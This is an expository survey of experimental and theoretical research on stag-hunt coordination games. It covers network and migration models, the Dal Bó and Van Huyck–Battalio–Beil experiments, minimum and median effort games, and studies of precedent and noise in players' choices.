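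### Networks in the laboratory

Experiments support the claim that a ring favours the risk-dominant equilibrium. In *Coordination and local interaction* (1998), subjects repeatedly played a three-player coordination game. Those who stayed in fixed groups quickly settled on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while those who played with their neighbours around a ring eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. The experiments in *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures* had a similar result, and the size of the neighbourhood made no difference in the long run.

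The evidence for other networks is less favourable to the models. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, had people play a stag hunt on a random network and on one made up of tightly knit cliques. Their simulations had predicted that the efficient outcome would be more common in the cliques, but in the experiment it was not. The subjects did not follow a pure best-response rule, and simulations using the rule they did follow agreed with the experiment. Predictions about networks depend on how people revise their choices as well as on who meets whom.

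### Moving to a better town

A stag hunter on the ring who has a hare-hunting neighbour must either tolerate that neighbour or hunt hare too. If people can choose whom they deal with, the stag hunter can also leave.

Oechssler's *Competition Among Conventions* (1993) models a population spread over several towns, where people hunt only with others from their own town. Each convention is already in use in some town. From time to time a person can move, and picks the town and action that currently pay most. Hare hunters see that people in the stag town get 5, so they move there and hunt stag, while nobody in the stag town gains by hunting hare. The whole population ends up hunting stag without anyone making a mistake. Oechssler proves that when the best symmetric equilibria are strict, the process can settle only on an efficient convention. His example is the growth of free trade in Europe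 as countries left protectionism to join the European Community.

This result assumes that at least one town already has the better convention. Oechssler later considered towns in which people at first choose at random, and found that many small towns do better than a few large ones. Suppose 100 hunters each toss a coin to choose between stag and hare. In one large town, the chance that more than 60 choose stag is about 2 percent. If they live in ten towns of ten, the chance that at least one town has more than six stag hunters is about 85 percent. If there is such a town, everyone else can then move there.

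Ely showed that mistakes can also lead players to the better equilibrium. In his model, a player who makes a mistake picks one of two islands and an action at random. If eleven hunters all hunt hare on one island, a single hunter who moves to the empty island and chooses stag gives the others a reason to follow. With a 5 percent mistake rate, somebody makes this move in about one period in eight. Ending the stag convention still takes five mistakes, so all-stag is stochastically stable.

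For stag hunting to last, the stag island must have room for newcomers. Anwar's model limits how many people an island can hold. Suppose 100 hunters live on two islands. If each island can hold 80, the population usually ends up with 80 stag hunters on one and 20 hare hunters on the other. Starting from hare on both islands, it takes 12 mistakes to convert an island with only 20 residents to stag, while it takes 32 to end the stag convention on the full island. If each island can hold only 55, it takes 27 mistakes to establish stag and 22 to end it, and both islands end up hunting hare. The outcome changes at a capacity of 60.

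Hunters may also choose partners one at a time. Goyal and Vega-Redondo studied players who pay for each link they form. In Weidenholzer's version, only the player who pays for a link earns anything from it. With the stag hunt's payoffs and a cost of *c* between 0 and 3, a hare hunter links to everyone and earns 3 − *c* per link. A stag hunter links only to other stag hunters and earns 5 − *c* from each. Stag is therefore the better choice when the share of stag hunters exceeds

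(3 − *c*)/(5 − *c*).

Stag is the better choice if the share of other players hunting stag is above 0.6 when links are free, or above one half when they cost 1. In a large population, all-hare is stochastically stable when links cost less than 1 and all-stag when they cost more, because costly links give stag hunters a reason to avoid hare hunters. The result also depends on the rules for forming links. In a related model by Jackson and Watts, both partners pay for a link, and both conventions are stochastically stable when costs are high.

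## Experiments with pairs of players

A learning theorist who wants to predict where a population of hunters will end up needs to know how many of them hunt stag at the start and how they respond to one another's choices. Economists have collected evidence on both since the 1980s by paying people to play stag hunts in the laboratory. The subjects, usually students, sit at separate computers and choose between actions with neutral names such as 1 and 2. They typically play several periods, each with a new partner, so that nobody can build a reputation.

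### Early results

In *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games*, Ross, Cooper and colleagues (1987) gave subjects a third action besides the two that formed equilibria. The third action was cooperative but dominated, meaning that some other action always paid more. With practice, subjects settled on a Nash equilibrium, though not always the better one. Changing the payoffs involving the dominated action could change which equilibrium they reached, even though no rational player would choose that action.

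The team's explanation was that subjects at first think they may be facing a cooperative partner. Suppose each hunter could also stay behind to guard the camp, and that the partner of a hunter who does so gets 10 from hunting hare and nothing from hunting stag. A hunter who expects the partner to hunt stag with probability 0.7, hunt hare with 0.2 and guard the camp with 0.1 earns 3.5 on average from stag and 3.7 from hare. Without the option of guarding, this hunter would have preferred stag.

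A second study by Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, *Communication in coordination games* (1992), used an ordinary stag hunt. Two stag hunters got 1,000 points each, a lone stag hunter got nothing, and a hare hunter always got 800, so stag was the better choice only if the other player was more than 80% likely to choose it. Without communication, subjects overwhelmingly chose hare. When both players could announce their intentions first, they always reached the better equilibrium, but when only one could, some pairs still failed. *A test of Aumann's conjecture* (Charness, 2000) also found that hare generally prevailed without communication, but there a written message from one player was enough to produce a high rate of coordination on stag, provided that the player sent it before acting. Farrell had doubted that Aumann's objection applied when the message came first.

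These results suggested that risk dominance was the better predictor. Straub (1995), in *Risk Dominance and Coordination Failures in Static Games*, tested it with five games whose thresholds ranged from 1/3 to 0.8. Ten people played each game for nine periods. Straub concluded that players fail to reach the better equilibrium only if the worse one is risk dominant, but may reach it even then.

### Games with the same threshold

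Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck published an experiment in 2001 with three games that all have a threshold of 0.8. The games differ in how much a player loses by choosing the wrong action:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's payoff if both hunt stag | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Payoff to a lone stag hunter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff to a hare hunter whose partner hunts stag | 35 | 40 | 42 |
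| Each player's payoff if both hunt hare | 40 | 20 | 12 |
| Average loss from hunting stag if the partner is equally likely to do either | 15 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

Sixty-four subjects played each of the three games for 75 periods. According to *When and Why?*, a survey of coordination experiments by Devetag and Ortmann (2006), subjects responded more strongly to their beliefs and settled down faster when errors cost more. Logit choice has the same property, whereas counting mistakes would not distinguish the games.

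In the third game, errors lose the fewest points, but hunting stag together also brings the largest gain over hunting hare together, 33 points instead of 5. Either difference could make subjects slower to give up on stag, which weakens the comparison.

*Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) describes two games that help to separate these explanations. They have the same threshold, 0.54, and the same total loss from deviating at the two equilibria, but the gap between the equilibrium payoffs is larger in one. In that game, 81 percent of subjects chose stag in the first round and 88 percent by round 75. In the other, the share fell from 64 to 50 percent. This suggests that subjects care about the size of the payoff gap, which neither risk dominance nor the threshold reflects.

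Silva proposes a measure that includes both considerations. Rescale the payoffs so that two stag hunters get 1 each and a lone stag hunter gets 0. Let α be what a hare hunter then gets if the partner hunts hare, and β if the partner hunts stag. Silva compares the appeal of stag's payoff with the appeal of hare's safety:

[e/(e + e^α)] / [e^α/(e^α + e^(1−β))].

A ratio above 1 favours stag. In the running example, α and β are both 0.6 and the ratio is 1.09. In the game that Cooper and colleagues used in 1992, both are 0.8 and the ratio is 0.85. Across ten experiments with 33 games, this measure predicted choices better than the alternatives Silva tried. But groups seem to need a ratio well above 1 before they settle on stag, so the outcome in the running example is hard to predict.

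Results from other experiments conflict on which features of the payoffs matter. Clark, Kay and Sefton found no difference in play between their two games when subjects could not communicate, although errors reduced payoffs by different amounts. In a 2003 experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, subjects responded to changes in risk dominance but not in payoff dominance, though they chose the payoff-dominant action more than half the time.

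### Eight experiments together

Dal Bó and colleagues tried to resolve such disagreements by pooling data from eight experiments, with 970 subjects and 18 payoff combinations. They included only experiments without communication in which subjects changed partners.

They compared games with different payoffs by the size of stag's basin of attraction, which is 0.4 in the running example and above 0.5 when stag is risk dominant.

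In the eighth period, the last that all the experiments reached, most subjects chose stag in both treatments where stag was risk dominant. Where it was not, the share choosing stag varied from 0 to 90 percent between treatments, and some sessions reached 100 percent. Basin size explained part of this variation. A basin larger by 0.1 went with an estimated stag share about 18 percentage points higher in period 8. Whether stag was risk dominant made no significant difference once basin size was taken into account.

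The pooled data contain little information about games in which stag is safer, because stag's basin was between 1/5 and 1/3 in 72 percent of the treatments. The experiments also differed in procedure. Among games with a basin of 0.2, subjects chose stag more often when they could expect to meet the same partner again several times.

### Sixteen games at once

Dal Bó and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment with a much wider range of games. In each of 15 periods, 70 students at Brown University saw 16 stag hunts on one screen and made a choice in each. Each student played all 16 games in a period with the same partner and never met that partner again. At the end, the experimenters drew one game from one period at random and paid $35 per 100 points earned in it.

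In every game, two stag hunters got 90 points each and two hare hunters got 60. The other payoffs varied. The table gives the percentage of subjects who chose stag in period 15, with the size of stag's basin in parentheses:

| Payoff to a hare hunter whose partner hunts stag | Lone stag hunter gets 40 | Lone stag hunter gets 30 | Lone stag hunter gets 20 | Lone stag hunter gets 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
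| 85 | 50 (0.20) | 21 (0.14) | 11 (0.11) | 9 (0.09) |
| 65 | 84 (0.56) | 36 (0.45) | 20 (0.38) | 10 (0.33) |
| 45 | 96 (0.69) | 80 (0.60) | 40 (0.53) | 19 (0.47) |
| 25 | 97 (0.76) | 96 (0.68) | 91 (0.62) | 57 (0.57) |

Payoff dominance predicts that subjects will choose stag in all 16 games. A majority chose stag in 11 games in the first period and in 7 in the last.

Risk dominance predicts better, with two notable exceptions. In the game with a basin of 0.53, stag is risk dominant, but only 40 percent of subjects chose it. In the game with a basin of 0.20, hare is risk dominant, but half of subjects chose stag. Against a partner equally likely to choose stag or hare, the better action earns only 2.5 points more in the first game and 7.5 points more in the second.

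Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that neither criterion reliably selects the equilibrium, and that the size of the basin helps to explain what people do. Still, risk dominance correctly predicts the majority's choice in 14 of the 16 games in this experiment, and subjects split evenly in one of the other two. Its main failing is that it doesn't distinguish among the games where stag is risk dominant. In those games, the share of subjects choosing stag ranges from 40 to 97 percent and rises steeply with the size of stag's basin. In the other games, the size of the basin has little effect.

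Groups playing the same game could also end up choosing stag at very different rates. In the game with a basin of 0.57, one session reached more than 90 percent stag, while another fell below 20 percent.

The first-period choices allow a rough test of whether the starting point decides the outcome. In 13 of the 16 games, the average share of players choosing stag moved away from the threshold, as learning without mistakes predicts. For example, in the game with a basin of 0.62 and a threshold of 0.38, the share rose from 73 percent in the first period to 91 percent. In the game with a basin of 0.38 and a threshold of 0.62, it fell from 47 percent to 20 percent.

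In the three exceptions, the share started above the threshold but fell. The shares are averages over four sessions, some of which may have started below the threshold. Still, all three errors were in the same direction, so subjects may need more evidence that others will hunt stag than the payoffs alone require.

### One game at a time

The pooled experiments found more stag hunting than the new one in games with medium-sized basins. Dal Bó and colleagues suspected that playing 16 games at once caused the difference, so they ran further sessions in which subjects played a single game for all 15 periods.

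One of these games had a basin of 0.38, close to the 0.4 of the running example. When subjects played it as one of sixteen games, the share choosing stag fell to 20 percent. When it was the only game they played, more of them chose stag from the start, and the share rose to a high level with experience, although hare was risk dominant. Stag was also more common in a second game, with a basin of 0.60, when subjects played only that game.

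They considered two explanations. The first was that sixteen games are harder to think about than one, so they ran another version in which subjects played one game with five actions instead of two. Subjects behaved much as they had with two actions, so having more choices does not seem to be the cause. The second was that subjects carried over habits from one game to the next. In the first period, subjects were more likely to choose stag in a game if stag had larger basins in the neighbouring games on the screen. This effect was no longer statistically significant by the last period.

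Neighbouring games might help explain why half the subjects chose stag in the game with a basin of only 0.20, since it was next to a game with a basin of 0.56. Their influence also limits what anyone can predict from a game's payoffs alone, because the same payoffs led to mostly stag or mostly hare depending on what else subjects were playing.

### Attitudes to risk

Aversion to risk raises the threshold for stag, which could explain why so many subjects choose hare.

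To check whether attitudes to risk affected behaviour, Dal Bó and colleagues paid another 70 subjects in lottery tickets. Each point raised the subject's chance of winning a fixed prize of $35 by one percentage point, so even a cautious person should try to earn as many points as possible on average. In the first period, these subjects behaved significantly differently from the others in 3 of the 16 games, but by period 15 there was no significant difference in any game.

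This result may mean that attitudes to risk matter little in stag hunts, or that the lottery payments failed to change how subjects treated risk. The published version of the paper describes the method as an attempt to make subjects neutral towards risk.

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, instead measured the guaranteed payment that each subject considered as good as playing a coordination game, and did the same for an ordinary lottery. Behaviour in the games was related to risk aversion, age and a taste for new experiences. The two studies are compatible, because more cautious people may choose hare more often without changing the group average much.

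Subjects may also treat losses differently from gains. Subtracting 4 from every payoff in the running example leaves the threshold at 0.6, but a hare hunter now loses 1 for certain, while a stag hunter wins 1 or loses 4. Devetag and Ortmann cite two experiments suggesting that people tend to avoid an action that guarantees a loss, which would favour stag here, but they consider the effect weak.

### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

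The size of a basin also helps predict cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. This game has only one equilibrium, in which both defect.

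Repetition can turn it into a stag hunt. Suppose that after every round there is a 75 percent chance of another, so that a match lasts four rounds on average. Consider two strategies. A player can always defect, or can cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good, a strategy known as grim. These are the average total payoffs to the player who chooses the strategy on the left:

| | if the other plays grim | if the other always defects |
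|---|---|---|
| Grim | 12 | 3 |
| Always defect | 8 | 4 |

Grim is the best response if the other player chooses it with probability above 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2, so its basin is 0.8. The basin shrinks to 0.5 if the chance of another round is 60 percent, and to about 0.31 if the chance is 55 percent. Cooperation is therefore risk dominant in this simplified game when the chance of another round is above 60 percent.

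In 2018, Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data on repeated prisoner's dilemmas from fifteen articles. They found little cooperation when it was not risk dominant, whatever the size of grim's basin. When it was risk dominant, cooperation increased with the basin. Dal Bó and colleagues observed almost the same pattern when subjects played 16 stag hunts at once. The similarity is useful because the repeated prisoner's dilemma has many more strategies than grim and always defect, and players cannot look up the basin in a payoff table.

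In a later study, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that subjects who chose stag in a stag hunt played once were more likely to cooperate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

### Payoffs that subjects see with an error

Global games theory predicts that players who see the payoffs with a small private error will all switch actions at the same cut-off. In a stag hunt, this is the point where hare becomes risk dominant. Experimenters can test the prediction by comparing these players with players who know the payoffs exactly.

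In *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) used a model of a currency attack. In some sessions they told all subjects the strength of the economy, and in others they gave each subject a private signal. Subjects used cut-offs in both conditions, and their behaviour differed only slightly. The cut-offs were closer to the theory's solution with private signals and closer to the payoff-dominant equilibrium with common information.

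Two results support the theory. When the experimenters changed the payoffs, the cut-offs moved in the direction the theory predicts. In the companion study of strategic uncertainty, the best response to what subjects did was close to the theory's solution. However, outcomes were about as predictable under common information as with private signals, although the theory allows several equilibria in the first case and only one in the second.

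Experiments with stag hunts give less support to the prediction that players choose the risk-dominant equilibrium. In 2000 Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio had groups of eight play 75 stag hunts in pairs. They changed the value of hare every period, along with the positions and names of the actions, so that subjects could not simply repeat an earlier choice. If two stag hunters get 1 each and a lone one gets nothing, hare is risk dominant when it is worth more than 0.5. In the games where hare was risk dominant, subjects chose stag 65 percent of the time during the first ten periods and about 90 percent during the last ten.

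In these games everyone knew the value of a hare. Van Huyck, Viriyavipart and Brown (2018), in *When less information is good enough*, compared this condition with one in which each subject saw only a private signal of that value. Two stag hunters got 500 points each and a lone stag hunter got 100, so the theory predicted that subjects with private signals would hunt stag only when a hare was worth less than 300. In both conditions play instead approached payoff dominance, under which subjects hunt stag whenever a hare is worth less than 500. One group of eight followed that rule perfectly in the last 50 periods.

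The cut-offs varied widely between subjects, from 289 to 511 with private signals and from 344 to 504 with public ones. In the groups with low cut-offs, many subjects said after the experiment that they had begun with low cut-offs, and the others said they had lowered theirs when they found that they could not coordinate at high ones. This resembles learning from a starting point more than step-by-step reasoning from extreme payoffs.

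Van Huyck and colleagues suspect that features of their design explain the high rate of stag hunting, and they do not conclude that payoff dominance is generally the better theory. Because the payoffs change every period, subjects play many games in which stag is clearly attractive, and they may carry the habit of choosing it over to harder cases.

### Partners who stay together

Most of these experiments deliberately prevent lasting relationships. Clark and Sefton tested the effect of this by having some subjects play a stag hunt repeatedly with the same partner and others with changing partners. In the first round, 60 percent of those with a fixed partner chose stag, compared with 30 percent of the others. No one had any experience with their partner yet, so the difference must come from what they expected to gain later. In the running example, a player who hunts stag while the partner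 hunts hare gives up 3 once, but gains an extra 2 in every later round if this persuades the partner to hunt stag too.

In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (Gill, Prowse and Reddinger, 2025), 606 students played matches of three rounds, keeping the same partner for all three rounds. In each round, players first decided whether to pay 15 points to improve the team's skill, which raised the payoff from successful teamwork for the rest of the match. They then chose between a team task and an individual task. The team task initially paid each player 87 if both chose it and 17 to a player who chose it alone, while the individual task always paid 73.

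The basin for the team task was therefore only 0.2 at the start. The students nevertheless chose the team task 86 percent of the time, compared with 9 to 50 percent for stag in games with similar or smaller basins in the experiment with 16 games. Investment makes the team task safer. If both players invest in the first round and each investment adds 10 points, the basin grows to 0.38. A player who invests also signals an intention to choose the team task, because the 15 points are wasted if the player then chooses the individual task. Gill and colleagues found that players were more likely to choose the team task after their partner had invested.

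The experiment was designed to study investment, so it does not separate these effects from others that could favour teamwork. Partners stayed together for three rounds, and the instructions used the words "team task" instead of a neutral label.

Coordinating on the team task did not ensure the best result. Players invested 65 percent of the time, and only 43 percent of matches were fully efficient. One reason is that investors ignore the benefit to their partner. In the last round, an investment costs the investor 15 points and gives them only 10, although the two players together would gain 20.

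Before these matches, Gill and colleagues had the students play seven ordinary stag hunts without telling them the results. Those who chose stag more often, especially when its basin was large, were later more likely to invest. Students who were better at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes also invested more, while scores on a reasoning test had only a weak effect. Some of the variation between groups in other experiments may therefore come from differences between their members.

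### The length of a session

The experiments that Dal Bó and colleagues pooled lasted between 8 and 75 periods. The eleven hunters who made mistakes 5 percent of the time needed about 9,000 periods on average to leave all-stag, so they would have less than a 1 percent chance of leaving it within 75 periods. A session in which everybody keeps hunting stag is therefore consistent with the theory that all-hare is stochastically stable. A move to hare within ten periods does not confirm the theory, because it usually means that too few people hunted stag at the start.

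The sessions are more informative about theories in which the starting point decides the outcome, since those theories predict what happens within a few periods. But they are too short to show whether the result would last. In the game where one group reached more than 90 percent stag and another fell below 20 percent, neither group played long enough to show whether its convention would survive occasional mistakes or the arrival of new members.

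Experiments in which subjects change partners match the assumption of random meetings in a large population, and subjects learn about that population only through the partners they meet. Colleagues or neighbours who expect to deal with one another for years are more like Clark and Sefton's fixed pairs, who were twice as likely as subjects with changing partners to begin by hunting stag.

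## Experiments with groups: precedent, group size and observed mistakes

A hunter with one partner has to judge only that partner's intentions. When success depends on everyone in a group, one reluctant member can spoil it, so each person needs confidence in all the others. Economists study this problem with games in which a player's payoff depends on the lowest or the middle choice in the group.

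### The minimum-effort game

The best-known experiment of this kind is by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty* (1990). Each player chooses an effort level from 1 to 7 and receives

$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort).

Suppose everyone chooses the same level. A player who alone goes one level higher pays $0.10 more and leaves the lowest effort unchanged. A player who alone goes one level lower saves $0.10 but loses $0.20 because the lowest effort falls. All seven outcomes in which everyone chooses the same level are therefore strict equilibria, and they pay each player from $0.70 at level 1 to $1.30 at level 7.

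If players could choose only level 7 or level 1, the game would be a stag hunt. Level 7 pays $1.30 if everyone else chooses it and $0.10 if anyone chooses 1, while level 1 always pays $0.70. Level 7 is the better choice if the chance that all the others choose it is above one half. With a single partner, that partner must be more likely than not to choose 7. In a group of 15 whose members decide independently, each of the other 14 must choose 7 with a probability of about 95 percent.

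*An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes groups of 14 to 16 students who played for ten periods and learned the lowest effort after each one. Their first choices varied widely, but effort fell quickly, and 72 percent reached level 1 within the ten periods. When the experimenters made effort free, 84 percent chose level 7 immediately, and 96 percent had reached it by the fifth period. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 percent were at level 1 within five periods. The students evidently understood their incentives, but their shared experience of level 7 did not keep them there once effort was costly again.

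Pairs behaved differently with the same payoffs. When students kept the same partner, 90 percent reached effort level 7 within seven periods, but effort showed no clear trend when partners changed every period.

### The median game

In a second experiment, published in 1991, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil replaced the lowest effort with the median, the middle choice when the players' efforts are put in order. Groups of nine usually played for

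$0.60 + $0.10 × (median effort) − $0.05 × (median effort − own effort)².

The game again has seven strict equilibria that pay from $0.70 to $1.30, but one or two low choices no longer hurt everybody. The median effort in the first period varied from group to group and was usually below 7. In all 12 trials, the group settled on its first-period median.

Crawford (1998), in *Traditional, Evolutionary, and Adaptive Approaches to Equilibrium Selection*, estimated the average effort that players had in mind at the start of each game:

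| Game | Players | Estimated average at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 14 to 16 | 5.45 | Fell towards level 1 in 9 of 9 trials |
| Minimum, changing partners | 2 | 4.30 | No clear trend in 2 of 2 trials |
| Median | 9 | 4.7 to 6.3 | Stayed near the first median in 12 of 12 trials |

The large groups in the minimum game began with higher effort than the pairs, so pessimism at the start cannot explain their collapse.

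The two games are hard to compare directly, however, because the median game also has larger penalties for choosing a number far from the group's, as Devetag and Ortmann point out. A player who chooses 7 when the median is 1 loses $1.10, whereas nobody can lose money in the minimum game. These penalties may have kept players close to the first median.

### Why large groups drift downwards

Crawford's first explanation, from 1991, uses basins of attraction. In his stag hunt, high effort gives a player 2 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, while low effort gives 1. If players meet in random pairs, high effort spreads whenever more than half the population chooses it. If the whole population plays together and the lowest choice counts, one person's low effort makes low effort the better choice for everyone. The basin of the high-effort equilibrium then contains only the state in which everybody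 chooses high effort.

This accounts for the direction of the drift but not for its speed or for what happens in the median game. In 1995 Crawford published a model in which players learn from experience but differ in what they conclude from it. Each player has a planned effort, and after every period adjusts it:

new plan = old plan + *b* × (announced result − old plan) + personal deviation.

The announced result is the group's minimum or median, and *b* is the fraction of the gap that players close each time. The personal deviation is random, averages zero, and represents one player's own reading of the situation.

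If 15 players' plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one effort level, the lowest plan is on average 1.74 levels below the group's mean. If *b* is 0.25, as Crawford estimated for the large groups, everyone moves a quarter of the way towards that minimum, and the mean falls by about 0.44 in one period. New differences between players' plans then produce another low choice and a further fall. With three players, the lowest plan is only about 0.85 levels below the mean, so the drift is about half as fast. The median game has no drift because a group's median is as likely to lie above the mean as below it.

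Adding up these movements gives the level at which the mean finally settles:

starting mean + *b* × μ × *S*.

Here μ is the average position of the announced result relative to the mean, which is −1.74 in this game, and *S* is the sum over all periods of the standard deviation of players' plans. Crawford thought *S* was unlikely to be less than 10 in the large-group minimum game, which puts the final mean at 5.45 − 0.25 × 1.74 × 10 = 1.10 or lower. Since effort cannot fall below 1, the group ends at the lowest effort level.

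This result depends on players continuing to disagree. If they differed only in their first plans, they would all move towards the first minimum without passing it, and the minimum would never change. But the disagreement must eventually fade for the group to settle. Once players have learned what to expect, the drift stops and the group stays where it is.

The payoffs explain why random pairs fit the model. Raising effort by one level costs half of what it earns if the partner's effort is higher, so it is worthwhile only when more than half of the possible partners choose a higher level. The best choice is therefore the population's median effort, and there is no drift. Students with a fixed partner could also choose high effort to influence that partner, which the model leaves out.

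Crawford contrasts his approach with stochastic stability, in which mistakes continue forever. That theory selects the lowest effort whenever the result depends on a choice below the median. It gets the direction right but misses the effect of group size, because it makes the same prediction for a group of three as for a group of fifteen. Crawford's model also suggests that the median game's record of 12 out of 12 exaggerates the influence of history, since the first median explains only 46 to 81 percent of the variation in the final one. In 500 simulations of the large-group minimum game, by contrast, effort fell to the lowest level every time.

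Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil also found that an auction can change where a group starts. In 1993 they had 18 people bid for nine places in a median game. In all eight trials, bidders pushed the price so high that they could recover it only at level 7, which the winners then reached. Crawford attributes this partly to selection, since the most optimistic people buy the places, and partly to the price itself, since each winner can infer from it that the others also expect high effort.

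### The cost of effort

Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, varied the cost of effort without changing which outcomes are equilibria. Students were paired, and each chose any effort from 110 to 170. Each earned, in cents, the lower of the two efforts minus *c* times their own effort. *c* was 1/4 in some sessions and 3/4 in others.

A player who knows the partner's effort does best to match it at either cost, so every common effort level is an equilibrium in both versions. The cost matters when the player is unsure what the partner will do, because overshooting the partner by one unit loses *c* and undershooting by one unit loses 1 − *c*. The player should therefore raise effort only while the chance that the partner is still higher exceeds *c*. With only two effort levels, the player should choose the higher one if the chance that the partner does so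 exceeds *c*. That threshold is 0.6 in the stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 0 and 3, which therefore corresponds to an effort cost of 0.6.

Average effort started near the middle of the range in both versions. In the last three of the ten periods, it was 159 when effort cost less and 126 when it cost more. Goeree and Holt explain this with logit choice, in which players are less likely to make a mistake the more it costs them. They estimated the amount of noise from the data, and the model then gave averages of 154 and 126.

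To test the model on new data, they kept the same noise level and predicted the results of games with three players:

| Three-player game | Cost of effort | Predicted average | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.1 | 154 | Stuck near 170 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 129 | Close to the prediction |
| Median | 0.1 | 150 | 157 |
| Median | 0.4 | 140 | 136 and 138 |
| Median | 0.6 | 130 | 113 |

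The model predicted the direction correctly every time but underestimated how far groups would move. It also did not explain differences between sessions with the same payoffs. One high-cost two-player session ended at 112 and another at 135, apparently because players in the first began more pessimistic.

When all *n* players in the minimum game choose the same effort, the potential equals that effort multiplied by 1 − *nc*. Maximising the potential therefore selects the highest effort if *nc* is below 1 and the lowest if it is above 1. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's original payoffs correspond to a cost *c* of one half, so *nc* was 7 to 8 in their large groups and exactly 1 in their pairs. The value for pairs fits the absence of a trend among students who changed partners.

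### Precedents set by chance

In the median game, a group that began at level 4 stayed there. The group may have followed precedent, meaning that people expected the earlier outcome to recur, or whatever led them to choose 4 at first, such as caution, may have continued to influence them. Al-Ubaydli (2009), in *How large looms the ghost of the past?*, separated the two explanations by setting the precedent at random.

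His game was close to the running example. Hare paid $3, and stag paid $5 if most of the group hunted stag and $1 otherwise. Seven players took part in the first two periods, and three of them played a third period together. In some sessions all seven were people, while in others four were computers that chose the same action in both periods and so determined the majority. The subjects knew that chance had determined the computers' choice and that only people would play in the third period.

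| How the precedent arose | Groups still hunting stag after a stag precedent | Groups still hunting hare after a hare precedent |
|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Chance, through the computers | 9 of 9 | 3 of 10 |

When people had created the precedent themselves, the share of groups hunting stag was 100 percentage points higher after a stag precedent than after a hare precedent. When computers had imposed a precedent at random, the difference was only 30 points, because seven of the ten groups forced into hare switched to stag as soon as the computers left. Al-Ubaydli also measured attitudes to risk with a series of lotteries and found that people who began with stag were significantly more willing to take risks. Some groups with a bad history may therefore do badly because of who is in them.

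The 30-point effect is uncertain, with a p-value of 0.08, and the twelve all-human groups came from only six original groups. The gap between the two conditions may also overstate the role of people's characteristics, because the computers removed one of the ways in which history normally works. Players can usually learn from a majority of human hare hunters what the remaining players will do, but a majority created by computers gives them no such evidence.

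Differences between groups also matter outside university laboratories. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, a 2025 experiment with 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages, found that groups settled into either lasting high or lasting low contributions to a common fund. In this public goods game, a purely selfish player does best by giving nothing, but many people give more when they expect others to. For them the game resembles a stag hunt, and small differences in a group's membership can lead to either high or low contributions.

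### How common coordination failure is

In 2003 the economist Colin Camerer concluded from this research that coordination failure is common. But in their 2006 review, Devetag and Ortmann concluded that it is the exception, both inside and outside the laboratory.

They do not dispute the original results, but they argue that modest changes to the design often prevent failure. Several teams repeated the minimum game with groups of 6 to 14 and saw the same collapse, and others repeated the median game and again saw groups stay where they began. But when Brandts and Cooper raised the payoff at the best equilibrium, players coordinated on it more. Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin gave players 101 effort levels instead of seven, so that trying a slightly higher effort cost little, and efforts tended to rise gradually.

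Communication helps in large groups as well as in pairs. Blume and Ortmann let players in both of the original games announce their intentions at no cost. Groups started closer to the best equilibrium and reached it quickly. Cachon and Camerer charged a fixed fee to play, which ended coordination failure. Players who had paid were certain to lose money at a bad equilibrium, so they could expect one another to aim for a better one.

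In his experiments on group size, Weber started with small groups that had learned to coordinate, then added people slowly and made sure that newcomers knew the group's history. High effort could then survive in groups of a size at which coordination usually fails. This fits Crawford's model, in which newcomers who know the history have less reason to disagree about what will happen next.

The review shows that people can usually avoid coordination failure if they can talk, gain experience cheaply or build up a group gradually. How often it occurs in practice depends on how often they can do these things. Devetag and Ortmann argue that real situations usually offer more of these opportunities than the original experiments did, but they acknowledge that a survey of laboratory results cannot settle this. Without such help, large groups in the minimum game still fail to coordinate very regularly.

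### How often people depart from the best response

Two experiments published in 2016 measured how often people depart from the best response to what others have just done, and whether they do so less often when it reduces their payoff more.

In *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games* (Mäs and Nax, 2016), people played coordination games on networks, and 96 percent of their decisions were best responses to the current situation. Players deviated less often when deviating lowered their payoff more, as under logit choice. Some people deviated more often than others, but there was little sign that deviations clustered over time or among neighbours.

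Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, used a game in which two groups want everyone to coordinate but prefer different actions. They ran 12 sessions, each with 20 subjects and 200 periods. In one version, 11 players preferred everyone choosing action *a* and nine preferred everyone choosing *b*. About 92 percent of choices were best responses to the previous period's choices. The experimenters made this more likely by showing subjects only the previous period's totals and giving them ten seconds to decide in most periods.

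The subjects' deviations did not follow logit choice, because they were no more frequent when the alternative paid more. In two of their three games, neither the payoff from the best response nor the payoff from deviating had a significant influence. Three other patterns stood out:

- Deviations became rarer as the session went on.
- They came in runs. Someone who had just deviated did so again about half the time, compared with 3 to 4 percent of the time for someone who had not.
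- They depended on which convention a person wanted. In the game with groups of 11 and nine, players who preferred *a* deviated 2 percent of the time when *a* was the best response and 16 percent when *b* was.

In a survey afterwards, some subjects said they had deviated to show others that they were unhappy with the current outcome. The runs fit this explanation, but they may have arisen partly because the computer repeated the previous choice of anyone who ran out of time.

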